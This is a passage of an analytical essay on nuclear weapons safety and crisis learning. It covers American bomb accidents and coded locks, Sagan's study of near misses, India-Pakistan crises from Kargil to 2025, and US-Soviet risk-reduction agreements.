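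The tour came a month before Goldsboro. American officials wanted the locks to prevent an ally from seizing a weapon, or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", a phrase quoted by the National Security Archive. Their fears had little to do with crashes. President Kennedy and his national security adviser stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way. On 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy decided to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those with American forces.

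Some officials resisted the locks. According to Stevens, some of the groups that studied the question in 1961 thought guards were enough, and the armed services insisted on changing the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link. The programme received the highest national priority in March 1963, as the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) records. But that August, officials put off deciding whether to fit locks to Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, until they had a feasibility report, according to the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). The early equipment also had trouble with batteries and chargers. The services feared this sort of failure because a flat battery could keep a commander from unlocking a weapon he had orders to use.

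The locks are the best American evidence that safer custody doesn't require an accident. The United States adopted them although nobody had seized a bomb, because visitors saw how easily someone could, a president took the danger seriously, and engineers had a suitable device. But an ally taking a bomb is much easier to imagine than a twisting bomb bay pulling out an arming pin, which almost nobody would have guessed could happen.

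### Palomares, Thule and the end of airborne alert

Most nuclear bombs contain ordinary explosive around a core of plutonium or uranium. Detonators set off the explosive at several points almost at once, and the shock squeezes the core evenly until a nuclear chain reaction starts. If a fire, a bullet or a fall sets off the explosive at one point, it squeezes the core unevenly, and a well-designed core should break apart without a significant chain reaction. A weapon is one-point safe if the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT in such an accident is no more than one in a million. One-point safety would not have helped at Goldsboro, where the danger was that the detonators would receive a normal signal and fire together.

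On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with the tanker refuelling it above Palomares, in Spain. The explosive in two of its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium. American crews removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation, and searchers took eighty days to recover one of the other bombs from the sea. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland, and the explosive in all four of its bombs went off. None of these six bombs produced a nuclear explosion. Designers had been working since the 1950s towards one-point safety, which is meant to prevent a nuclear explosion if a bomb's explosive is set off at a single point, so this protection predated both accidents.

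The formal rule had a loophole, however. In 1967 officials learned that one design had about a one-in-1,000 chance of a nuclear yield if the explosive went off at a particular point. The design could still meet the overall limit of one in a million if an accident had only a one-in-1,000 chance of striking that point. In April 1968 a stricter rule closed the loophole by limiting the chance of a nuclear yield to one in a million wherever the detonation started.

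The Defense Department tightened the rule for the bombs' electrical systems in the same spring. Carl Walske, the official responsible, had noticed that it was unclear what the existing standard of one in a million applied to. If it applied to each weapon, then 10,000 weapons carried a total risk of about one in 100, which he thought no politician could accept. His letter of 14 March 1968 set a limit of one in a billion over each weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million for each weapon in an accident. The first limit reduces the total risk for 10,000 weapons to one in 100,000. Stevens dates the safety discussions from 1967, so Thule can't have started them. Thule came less than two months before Walske's letter, and the National Security Archive credits it and Palomares together with setting off the safety review.

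After Palomares, an air force committee under the physicist Edward Teller recommended studying a mechanical block inside each bomb to make an accidental nuclear yield even less likely. The Livermore weapons laboratory had shown in the early 1960s that such a block was practical. Jack Howard, a senior manager at Sandia, urged caution because Livermore's version combined accident safety with control over who could use the weapon, and he wanted them separate.

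The air force cut back airborne alert after Palomares and ended it after Thule. Arms Control Wonk (2013) points out that this was seven years after Goldsboro. The air force could have kept the bombs on the ground at any time, without any new technology. Stevens understood that officials had been rethinking the flights before Thule, because the flights were expensive and missiles in silos and submarines had taken over the most urgent targets. The accident at Thule probably determined when the flights ended, but the missiles made them much easier to give up. A country that still depended on its bombers might have continued the flights after such an accident.

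### Whether organizations learn from near misses

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used the American record to test two theories about dangerous technology. Researchers who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control argued that some organizations run hazardous operations with remarkably few accidents by putting safety first, keeping backups for people and equipment, training constantly and correcting their mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought serious accidents were bound to happen eventually in systems that have many hidden connections and are tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene.

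Sagan found a long list of near misses in nuclear forces, although he had expected them to be a favourable case for the optimists because they had money, discipline and an obvious reason to be careful. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sent pilots running to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

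The bomber patrol over Thule was one of Sagan's examples of a backup that added to the danger. The air force kept a bomber circling above the base's missile-warning radar so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. If the bomber had crashed into the base and one of its bombs had exploded, headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, much as it would in a real attack.

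Sagan also explained why organizations learn so little from near misses. The causes are often unclear, so people can draw whichever lesson suits them. Senior officers protect themselves by blaming the operators. Operators who expect blame hide their mistakes, and secrecy keeps units from learning from each other's experience.

Sandia's records contain examples of each kind of obstacle. Carlson had to collect his accident data from reluctant armed services. In 1962 crews unloaded four bombs from an aircraft and found their switches in the armed position. A seven-month investigation traced the fault to a loose nut that had shorted a disused heating circuit to an arming line, but the Defense Department did not classify the event as an accident. When Sandia's managers considered proposing a refit of older bombs in 1974, two vice presidents objected, partly because it would suggest that the laboratory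 had been imperfect.

The optimists can find support in the same records, which show a small failure in one weapon leading to a repair in another. After the rocket motors of a non-nuclear missile fired on an aircraft carrier's deck, Sandia engineers searched the whole stockpile for parts that radio waves might set off. They found one type of bomb with such a part in a critical place, and the military put those bombs in storage until engineers had redesigned the circuit. It may have helped that Sandia's engineers stayed for whole careers while military officers soon moved on to other posts, though this is the view of Stevens, who was a Sandia engineer himself.

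The United States' record is too small to settle the dispute, though it provides the optimists' best argument. The country has never had an accidental nuclear detonation, not even a partial one, as Reese noted in a text for a military medical course. But air force aircraft were involved in only 25 nuclear weapons accidents between 1950 and 1968, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*. By the 3/n rule used earlier for wars, 25 accidents without a detonation are compatible with a true risk as high as 12 percent per accident. The risk could be even higher for complete weapons, because many of the early bombs had no core inside and could not have produced a nuclear explosion. Sagan's account fits Goldsboro better, because the breakup alone defeated several safeguards that were supposed to be separate.

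### Smaller arsenals

In *Less is More* (1997), Jordan Seng argued that small nuclear states should find their weapons easier to control than the superpowers did. Small states have fewer weapons, sites and people to supervise. They can protect their forces by hiding them, without keeping them ready to fire immediately or giving authority to distant commanders.

Walske's limit for normal conditions allowed a total risk of one in 100,000 across 10,000 weapons. A state with ten weapons would face the same total risk even if each weapon were a thousand times more likely to go off by accident. However, such a state is probably less able to afford elaborate safety tests. It will also have fewer minor accidents to learn from, so it might not discover a fault until its first serious accident.

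Feaver replied to Seng the same year, arguing that the always/never problem would persist in new nuclear states. Fear of losing a small force can still push their leaders to delegate control. The evidence has not improved much since then. Arceneaux's *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* (2021) finds that scholars have paid little attention to these debates since the 1990s, and that Feaver's and Sagan's theories remain the most direct attempts to explain command and control.

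China took an early risk that a more cautious state might have avoided. On 27 October 1966, two years after its first nuclear test, it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across hundreds of kilometres of its own territory. The warhead exploded over the test site as planned, but a failure in flight could have dropped it on people below. Inexperience doesn't fully explain such risks, because the United States was already an experienced nuclear power when it fired a live nuclear warhead from a submarine in May 1962. That missile flew over the Pacific, which was safer, but Stevens found no sign in the available records of a special safety study beforehand.

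India had an accident long after its early years as a nuclear state. On 9 March 2022 an Indian air force unit accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and came down near the town of Mian Channu. It killed nobody, and Pakistani officials said it carried no warhead. India acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. In August the air force announced that an inquiry had found three officers mainly responsible for the launch because they had departed from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them. In a later court case the air force said the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors plugged in.

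The missile was conventional, so the accident doesn't show how India guards its nuclear weapons. But a Pakistani radar operator could not have been sure it was conventional while it was in the air. The Indian government said it would review its procedures but did not publish the inquiry's report, so outsiders can't tell whether engineers also changed the equipment. If the only remedies were dismissals and a reminder to unplug the connectors, another tired crew could make the same mistake. Long experience had not prevented the error, which happened 48 years after India's first nuclear explosion.

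### How long known remedies waited

The longest American delay followed laboratory work. After Thule, Sandia engineers studied how fire and crushing affect a bomb's wiring, and found that charred circuit boards could conduct electricity where they should not. Their solution combined two kinds of component. A strong link blocks the firing circuit until it receives a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. A weak link is a part the bomb needs to detonate, designed to fail early in a fire, disabling the bomb before the strong link fails.

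In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, formally recommended that the government retire or refit seven types of air-delivered weapon over the next decade and replace four others. According to Stevens, officials mostly responded by asking for more studies. The Defense Department accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979, but the SRAM-A missile remained on alert bombers. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn heard a briefing on weapon safety at Sandia and offered to raise the issue with the energy secretary. The defense secretary took the missile off alert aircraft in 1990.

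| Remedy | When it was available | When officials acted | What prompted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the cords from the Goldsboro type of bomb | Before the crash | 1961 | Goldsboro |
| Coded locks for weapons in NATO | 1960, as a working idea | 1962 | Fear of seizure or unauthorized firing |
| Ending airborne alert | At any time | 1968 | Thule, once missiles had made the flights less necessary |
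| Taking the SRAM-A off alert | At any time; concerns from about 1974 | 1990 | Years of warnings, then political attention |

In most of these cases, engineers or visiting officials had identified the danger or designed the remedy before an accident happened. Accidents mattered more for getting remedies adopted than for revealing dangers, because they made further delay hard to defend. Kennedy's fear of a stolen bomb had the same effect, so a determined leader can sometimes get remedies adopted without an accident. When there was neither an accident nor such a leader, the clean record became a reason to wait. In the 1970s, according to the National Security Archive, senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvements would do, since no weapon had yet gone off by accident.

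## What India and Pakistan learned after 1998

A government can test its beliefs about a rival only by seeing how the rival responds. India and Pakistan have fought or nearly fought six times since their nuclear tests of May 1998. Four of these crises began in Kashmir, which both countries claim. A ceasefire line, the Line of Control, divides the region between them. The crises since 2001 have followed a pattern in which militants attack a target in India, India blames Pakistan, and both governments have to judge how much force they can use without starting a nuclear war.

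Two recent accounts describe what each government concluded. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) concentrates on Pakistan, where Moeed Yusuf was national security adviser until 2022. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026), by Sood, a former diplomat, gives the Indian side. Each account tends to present its own side as the more restrained one, so any criticism of that side is more useful than the praise.

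### Kargil

In February 1999 the two prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee of India and Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan, met in Lahore, and peace seemed possible. Sood thinks their gestures reflected a belief that nuclear weapons had made war over territory pointless. But Pakistan's army assumed that the weapons would deter India from responding with full force, and it was already preparing to send soldiers across the Line of Control near Kargil. That spring the soldiers occupied heights overlooking the road that supplies Indian troops in Ladakh, on the Chinese border.

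India attacked uphill and used its air force, but ordered its pilots not to cross the line. It also intercepted phone calls between Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and his chief of staff. The calls proved that the "militants" on the heights were soldiers, and India shared the transcripts with other governments. China advised a return to the earlier positions. When Sharif flew to Washington in July, President Clinton told him to withdraw.

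According to Khan and Jacobs, India's leaders were pleasantly surprised by the world's sympathy over the 1999 Kargil war, while Pakistan's were shaken by condemnation and isolation. India concluded that it could fight a limited war against a nuclear opponent, and its leaders called for a declared nuclear doctrine. Pakistan was more concerned with controlling its weapons, since both countries had gone to war without clear arrangements for nuclear alerts. Under Musharraf, who took power in a coup in October 1999, Pakistan built a strong central command, screened its personnel and gave priority to coded locks.

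Pakistan's changes probably made an unauthorized launch less likely. India's lesson was riskier because India had fought on its own side of the Line of Control, against an obvious intruder. It could not count on the same sympathy or the same Pakistani restraint if its own troops crossed the border.

### One standoff, two opposite lessons

India tested the idea of limited war two years later. After gunmen attacked its parliament on 13 December 2001, it mobilized nearly 800,000 troops and demanded that Pakistan hand over suspects and end militancy for good. Indian officials said publicly that a limited war would not escalate. But Khan (2015) explains in *South Asia* that India's main attacking forces took nearly three weeks to reach their positions. By then Pakistan had reinforced the border and foreign governments had stepped in.

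In January 2002 President Musharraf banned five militant groups. That month General Khalid Kidwai, who oversaw Pakistan's nuclear forces, told two visiting Italian physicists that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered much of its territory, destroyed much of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilized it from within. On 14 May militants killed more than 30 people in an attack on a bus and an Indian army camp at Kaluchak. Pakistan tested three nuclear-capable missiles within four days at the end of the month. In early June Richard Armitage, the American deputy secretary of state, got Musharraf to pledge that he would permanently stop militants from crossing the Line of Control, and relayed the pledge to Delhi. India began withdrawing its troops in October.

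Khan and Jacobs find that both sides learned "different and exaggerated lessons" from this. India concluded that a long mobilization could force Pakistan to change its policy, while Pakistan concluded that its own mobilization and nuclear weapons had deterred India. Both lessons had some basis, since Musharraf did make the pledge, and Vajpayee's national security adviser later said he had been fairly certain that Pakistan would threaten nuclear use if Indian troops crossed the border.

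India and Pakistan each gave their own firmness too much credit for the outcome and left out the United States, which had done much to arrange it. The United States needed Pakistani troops on the Afghan frontier, so it had its own reasons to prevent a war. It assured Pakistan that India would not attack, obtained concessions from Pakistan and then pressed India to accept them. Khan and Jacobs conclude that American intervention defused almost all the crises of the first decade after the tests.

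Two countries can keep believing opposite lessons from a crisis that ended without war, because the outcome rarely proves either one wrong. India may have held back because Pakistan deterred it or because it had gained enough of what it wanted, and each government could choose the more flattering explanation. After the Goldsboro crash, by contrast, engineers could recover the bomb and check which switches had operated.

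### Musharraf in May 2002

Cohen argues that the standoff made Musharraf more cautious, in line with his theory that leaders become cautious after fearing imminent nuclear war. He dates Musharraf's fear to the end of May 2002, when Musharraf reportedly hardly slept. On 1 June Musharraf warned publicly against miscalculation on either side. A year later he said he was "two hundred percent" sure there would be no war, because both countries' leaders knew its hazards. Cohen finds no such statements after Kargil or the attack on parliament. He adds that Pakistan's English-language newspapers gave the crisis about eight times as much coverage in the last week of May as in December 2001. However, coverage is a better measure of the public's alarm than of Musharraf's.

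The change in policy is easier to measure. By Cohen's figures, deaths in the Kashmir conflict rose from 30 in 1988 to nearly 2,000 in 1992 and more than 4,500 in 2001, then fell steadily, almost returning to their pre-1990 level by 2012. (He also calls 2012 "almost as dangerous as 1999", which contradicts these figures and is probably a slip.) Musharraf and Manmohan Singh, Vajpayee's successor, authorized secret talks that may have come close to settling the Kashmir dispute.

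The dates fit Cohen's theory less well. Musharraf banned the militant groups in January 2002, and the authorities detained more than 800 people the next day, four months before the fear that supposedly made him cautious. In December, seven months after that fear, he said that if Indian troops moved one step across the border, the war would not be conventional. Cohen could reply that a threat to deter an invasion is different from a threat to gain territory, and that the danger had passed by then.

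Yusuf and Zeb also describe Musharraf as cool-headed during the weeks when Cohen thinks he was terrified. He publicly urged prudence about nuclear weapons at least five times between May and July. But he could have been frightened and still sounded calm, especially if he wanted to reassure Washington. In an earlier article, Cohen wrote more cautiously that Musharraf "may have" become more moderate after fearing nuclear war.

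American pressure is the main rival explanation. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States had demanded that Pakistan rein in militants, and Cohen concedes that this pressure is hard to separate from fear because the two coincided. He argues that Musharraf offered Washington little more than words, since Pakistan handed no militants over to India and released many of those it had arrested. But Sood's account suggests that Pakistan made large concessions. Sood, who has little reason to flatter Pakistan, reports that firing and infiltration across the Line of Control had fallen by 90 percent by late June, within weeks of Armitage's visit, and that Pakistan later began dismantling training camps near the line.

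The secret talks are better evidence for Cohen's argument, because Armitage had asked for an end to infiltration, not a settlement of the whole dispute. Pressure probably explains most of the sudden drop in June 2002. Fear may help explain why Musharraf kept looking for a settlement after the immediate pressure eased. The death figures can't be used to choose between these explanations, since they also depend on what Indian forces and the militants did.

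### Mumbai

Musharraf resigned in August 2008. On 26 November ten members of Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, began an attack on Mumbai that lasted three days and killed 174 people. Sood thinks there is credible evidence that Pakistan's military intelligence service was involved, though Pakistan's government denied any part in the attack. If Sood is right, the Pakistani state had not adopted Musharraf's caution. If the militants acted alone, the attack reveals little about what Pakistan's leaders had learned, but it shows that their learning does not do much to protect India.

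India did not retaliate militarily. Sood, who spoke to some of the people involved, found two explanations in Delhi. Some thought Pakistan's readiness to use nuclear weapons first had deterred India. Others thought India could not hit the group's leaders without killing bystanders. The government instead relied on foreign pressure, which won it sympathy and led Pakistan to arrest several of the group's leaders. Indian policymakers considered this only a partial success and concluded that they needed to have a military option ready before the next attack.

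According to Yusuf and Zeb, Pakistan's leaders became more confident in their deterrent and in American mediation. They also worried that nuclear threats would now turn the United States against them, because the attackers had come from Pakistan. India's restraint therefore seems to have strengthened Pakistan's belief that the existing arrangement worked, just as India was deciding to abandon it.

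More than ten years after their nuclear tests, India and Pakistan had still not learned to talk directly. During the 2008 Mumbai attack, Pakistan's president, Asif Zardari, took a call from a man who claimed to be India's foreign minister and threatened an imminent attack. Pakistan's military took extra precautions. The caller was a jailed member of al-Qaeda, and the confusion lasted for hours, until the American secretary of state established that the call was a hoax.

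### Two sound solutions that raise the risk

India had mobilized too slowly in 2001, so its planners proposed keeping smaller combined forces ready to enter Pakistan within 72 to 96 hours, a plan that became known as Cold Start. These forces would damage the Pakistani army near the border and leave before foreign governments could intervene or Pakistan felt threatened enough to use nuclear weapons. Sood notes that Indian officials said they had not adopted the plan. Pakistan still prepared for it by shortening its own mobilization, and in 2011 it revealed the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, meant for use against an invading force.

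Each plan is simple learning in Nye's sense, and each responds to a real problem. India wanted a way to punish Pakistan without a full war, and Pakistan wanted to make even a small invasion too dangerous. Together, the plans can still leave both countries worse off, which can be illustrated with invented figures.

Suppose militants will attack India ten times. If India's only military option is a full invasion with a 20 percent chance of provoking nuclear use, it never invades, so it runs no such risk. If India can instead make a quick, shallow incursion with a 2 percent risk, it does so after five of the attacks. The chance that at least one incursion leads to nuclear use is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent. Pakistan then deploys battlefield nuclear weapons, which raise the risk of each incursion to 10 percent and deter India from all but one. Pakistan suffers one incursion instead of five,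 but the overall risk of nuclear use is still about 10 percent. If India underestimates the new danger and makes two incursions, the risk is 19 percent.

India could easily underestimate the risk of nuclear use. Under its doctrine, India would retaliate massively for any nuclear attack on its forces, even those on Pakistani soil. Khan describes how each side might trust its own threat too much. Indian leaders might send troops across the border because they believe the threat of massive retaliation would deter Pakistan from using a few small nuclear weapons. Pakistani leaders might use those weapons anyway because they doubt that India would destroy Pakistani cities while Pakistan still had enough weapons to destroy Indian ones.

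Pakistan's short-range missiles also make the always/never problem worse, because Indian troops may overrun them before Pakistan can use them unless officers near the front can fire without waiting for orders. Moving the missiles forward early might deter India, or it might tempt India to destroy them first.

The two plans also leave less time for mediation, which had ended most of the earlier crises. Armitage reached the region about three weeks after the Kaluchak attack. A war fought on the Cold Start timetable could have ended or gone nuclear by then.

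### Raids, air strikes and missiles

India has so far chosen other ways to retaliate. On 18 September 2016 militants killed 19 soldiers at an army camp in Uri. Ten days later Indian special forces crossed the Line of Control at five points and returned before dawn. India had probably made similar raids before, but this time it announced the raids publicly. Pakistan denied they had happened, which spared its government pressure to respond. Foreign governments did not criticize India.

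Yusuf and Zeb suspect that India drew the wrong lesson from Pakistan's denial in 2016. They quote an Indian journalist who thought Pakistan's failure to retaliate had encouraged the belief in Delhi that a "new normal" existed. Pakistan avoided a crisis in 2016, but the way it did so may have helped to cause the one in 2019.

That crisis began on 14 February 2019, when a suicide bomber killed at least 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama. Twelve days later Indian aircraft bombed what India called a militant training camp at Balakot. It was India's first strike on Pakistan outside Kashmir since the 1971 war. Pakistan decided that denying this strike too would invite more. The next day its aircraft locked on to Indian military targets and, by the Pakistani account, deliberately dropped their weapons about 500 yards away. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and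 captured its pilot. India then prepared to fire missiles, and Pakistan returned the pilot.

Once again, each side credited itself. Indian officials said that the threat of missiles had made Pakistan free the pilot, and the government claimed to have called Pakistan's nuclear bluff. Kidwai, by then retired, said that Pakistan's response had restored stability and prevented any new normal. Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, later wrote that each side had believed the other was preparing for nuclear war until American officials persuaded them otherwise. BASIC's *Restraint at Risk* notes that others dispute his account, and Yusuf and Zeb report that Pakistani leaders saw no real sign that India was arming its missiles with nuclear warheads.

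On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam. India struck nine sites on 7 May, including the headquarters of two militant groups in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland. Both sides used drones and missiles over four days. On 10 May India hit nine airfields, and a ceasefire followed that afternoon.

| Attack in India | India's response | Pakistan's answer |
|---|---|---|
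| Parliament, 2001, and Kaluchak, 2002 | Ten-month mobilization, no attack | Counter-mobilization and missile tests |
| Mumbai, 2008 | Diplomatic pressure | Arrests, and a warning that it would retaliate if attacked |
| Uri, 2016 | Ground raids just across the Line of Control | Denial that they had happened |
| Pulwama, 2019 | Air strike beyond Kashmir | Air raid in Kashmir; one Indian jet shot down |
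| Pahalgam, 2025 | Missiles and drones against Punjab, then airfields across the country | Several Indian jets probably shot down; drones and short-range ballistic missiles |

### Learned limits or growing confidence

Sood thinks Indian and Pakistani leaders have been rather skilled at containing escalation after the initial violence. In 2025 India began by avoiding military targets, then immediately told Pakistan's army that the operation was over unless Pakistan escalated. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early assessment of the fighting, also finds that both sides tried to calibrate their attacks. It puts the total dead at probably fewer than 200, while Kargil killed more than 1,000. The deadliest fighting since the 1998 tests thus came in the first year, and the fighting in the twenty-seventh was far less deadly, roughly as the nuclear learning hypothesis predicts.

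Both governments have also made fewer provocative references to nuclear weapons with each crisis, according to Yusuf and Zeb. In 2025 Pakistan's prime minister called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, then cancelled it. Leaders also seem to have learned to let each other end a crisis. BASIC says these crises have stayed limited partly because each government could tell its own public that it had won, and both declared victory in 2025. Pakistan's calm response after India accidentally fired a missile into its territory in 2022 is consistent with such learning.

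Some of this evidence is ambiguous. The Stimson Center finds no sign that either side's crewed aircraft entered the other's airspace in 2025, but it attributes this to fear of air defences, which is not the same as restraint. Leaders may talk less about nuclear weapons because they have become more careful, or because they no longer expect anybody to use them. If they no longer expect nuclear use, they will feel freer to use other kinds of force.

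The table also supports the other reading, that crises are becoming more severe. India went a short way across the Line of Control in 2016, beyond Kashmir in 2019, and into Pakistan's heartland and air bases in 2025. The South Asia analyst Michael Kugelman said in an interview that neither country had used so much force in so many places since going nuclear (Tiezzi 2025, *Michael Kugelman*). The Stimson Center expects later crises to be more severe still. *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) makes the same forecast in its title. Stimson adds that each side was sometimes surprised by the other's choices in 2025, and probably saw escalation in some responses that the other considered proportionate.

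Sood himself identifies a missed chance to stop after the first night, when India could claim to have punished the militants and Pakistan to have shot down five jets. The fighting went on for three more days. By the end, according to RUSI's *What can be learned from the latest conflict between India and Pakistan?* (2025), air strikes close to Pakistan's nuclear command sites may have convinced major powers that events were getting out of control.

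Some Pakistani commentators welcome this kind of fighting. Stratheia's *Deterrence Escalation Control in the 2025 India Pakistan Conflict*, a partisan piece, argues that limited conflicts favour Pakistan as long as it can control escalation. India's planners seem to have believed much the same about India, but the two sides can't both be right about who controls escalation.

The second reading fits the record better. The limit has moved outwards with every retaliation since 2016, whereas one that the two governments had learned should have stayed roughly where it was. They seem to have learned to avoid a ground invasion and open preparations for nuclear use, but they have treated more and more of what falls short of those steps as safe, like the state in the earlier example that grew bolder with each piece of territory it seized. However, three retaliations are few, and the fall in deaths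 since Kargil counts against this reading.

The promises both countries made after the ceasefire could also lead to escalation. India has said it will treat any future terrorist attack as grounds for war, and it has suspended the treaty that shares the rivers of the Indus basin. Pakistan has said it would consider any diversion of its water an act of war. It also promises to answer an Indian attack with "quid pro quo plus", a somewhat larger response. If both sides answer every attack with a larger one, the fighting can end only when one of them stops doing so.

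India and Pakistan may have needed an outsider to end the fighting in 2025. On 8 May the American vice president, J.D. Vance, called it "none of our business", but within two days he and the secretary of state were pressing both governments for a ceasefire. The United States had also stood back in 2019 until the two air forces clashed. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) describes the two countries' reliance on mediators as outsourcing the control of escalation to third parties. Leaders who expect a mediator may take risks they would otherwise avoid, so these crises can't show whether they would have stopped on their own. India denies that the United States had any part in the 2025 ceasefire. If its leaders believe this, they will enter the next crisis convinced that the last one ended without American help.

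## How lessons pass from one nuclear state to another

India and Pakistan had fifty years of Cold War history to study before their 1998 nuclear tests, yet they fought at Kargil a year later. This supports the claim that each new nuclear state must learn from a crisis of its own, but the claim fits other cases badly. The United States and the Soviet Union learned from each other while they were still enemies, and Britain and France have had nuclear weapons for more than sixty years without causing anything like the Cuban missile crisis.

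### What two rivals learned together

The table lists the five areas of the US–Soviet nuclear relationship in which Nye found different degrees of learning. The verdicts are a rough judgement, not Nye's own, based on the agreements the two governments signed and their actions.

| Area | What the two governments came to share | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive power | The facts early on; in 1985, a joint statement that a nuclear war cannot be won | Far, but slowly |
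| Control | The hotline of 1963 and the accidents agreement of 1971 | Far in communication; each side still judged its own safeguards |
| Proliferation | The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 | Far |
| Arms race stability | Limits on missile launchers and missile defences in 1972 | Partway; the limits did not cover the number of warheads on each missile |
| Force structure | A wish for forces that could survive an attack | Least; they never agreed on what the forces should be able to destroy |

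The lesson in the first row took so long to learn because people who knew the same facts still disagreed about policy. Nye quotes two Soviet officers who disagreed in 1965, three years after the Cuban crisis. General Talenskii thought it a dangerous illusion that thermonuclear war could still serve political ends. Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned that ruling out victory in advance would lead to "moral disarmament". Both men knew what the bombs did and had lived through the crisis. Their disagreement suggests that one frightening crisis was not enough to teach the Soviet state that it could not win a nuclear war.

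A small example from the last row involved no fright. In the 1980s the US Air Force was considering whether to put long-range missiles on trains, which are harder to find than silos. A Pentagon official told Nye in 1987 that the air force decided it might be safe enough to keep the trains in garrisons after it saw the Soviet Union doing this with its SS-24 missile. This is second-hand learning between enemies who were only watching each other. It is also simple learning, about where to keep a missile, and the evidence is one interview. The air force may have wanted garrisons anyway, since they are cheaper than keeping trains constantly moving. President George H. W. Bush cancelled the plan in 1991.

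The agreement on proliferation is more important. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) compares it with two earlier American attempts to cooperate with Moscow on nuclear risks. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other fly over its territory to look for signs of an attack, and the Soviet government refused within two weeks. A pause in nuclear testing began in 1958 and lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The third attempt, on proliferation, succeeded. The United States had been planning a nuclear-armed NATO fleet, which Soviet leaders feared would bring West Germany closer to a bomb. Between 1964 and 1966 the two governments agreed on arrangements that kept the status quo in Europe and denied West Germany a nuclear force of its own, which removed the main obstacle to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

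Both failures began before the Cuban crisis and the success came after it, so fear caused by the crisis could explain the difference. McDonnell instead finds that such cooperation works best when neither side expects to gain an advantage over the other, leaders are thinking years ahead, and cheating is hard to hide. Stopping West Germany from getting a bomb met all these conditions fairly well. The test moratorium did not, because scientists were unsure whether they could detect a secret underground test. Three cases chosen partly for their outcomes can't show which explanation is right, and both may be, since a frightened leader may well start thinking further ahead. But the moratorium does show that the rivals could restrain themselves for a while before the Cuban crisis.

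Public protest also influenced the test ban. Knopf found that Eisenhower was not instinctively drawn to halting tests, but that protests in the United States and abroad led his administration to give the subject priority. The protests were prompted in part by a 1954 accident, when fallout from an American test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. People in many countries far from the accident learned from it.

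### The hotline and the accidents agreement

During the Cuban crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. Eight months later, on 20 June 1963, the two governments signed the hotline agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963, copy published by the Federation of American Scientists). It required each government to keep the link working continuously on its own territory and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The link joined two teletype terminals by one wire telegraph circuit and one radio telegraph circuit, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013). In his statement on the day of the signing (1963), Kennedy called the agreement a "first step" against war by accident or miscalculation.

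The crisis prompted the two governments to build the hotline, but officials had thought of it long before. According to PNND, a network of legislators who work on disarmament, the idea and some drafts dated from 1954. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, adds that by early 1962 both governments had submitted draft disarmament treaties that provided for rapid communication between heads of state. Similarly, the remedy for the problem at Goldsboro existed before the crash, but the air force hurried to apply it only afterwards.

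Neither Washington nor Moscow had to use the hotline or tell the truth on it. Its value depends on both leaders wanting to be understood, and in 1963 both had recently learned to want this. The two governments first used it in 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

The accidents agreement of 30 September 1971 asked for more. Its main duties, as summarized by PNND and the Federation of American Scientists, were these:

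- each government would maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use, by whatever measures it considered necessary;
- it would notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, or if its warning systems picked up unidentified objects and this created a risk of nuclear war;
- it would give advance notice of missile launches that went beyond its own territory in the other's direction;
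- it would use the hotline when something needed clearing up quickly.

The first duty is the weakest because each government decided for itself what was necessary and nobody inspected the result. The duties to notify are stronger. An officer who sees something odd on a radar screen knows that the other side has promised to explain it, and can therefore infer more from its silence than before.

The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents is hard to tie to one scare. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) traces it to the long negotiations over limits on strategic arms and to a general concern that a malfunction, a human failure or an unauthorized act could start a war. Steven Miller, in *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order*, argues that the crises and near misses of the early Cold War spurred the whole effort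 at arms control. Both accounts can be right, since by 1971 the Cuban missile crisis was nine years past, and officials who met regularly to discuss missiles could deal with accidents as routine business.

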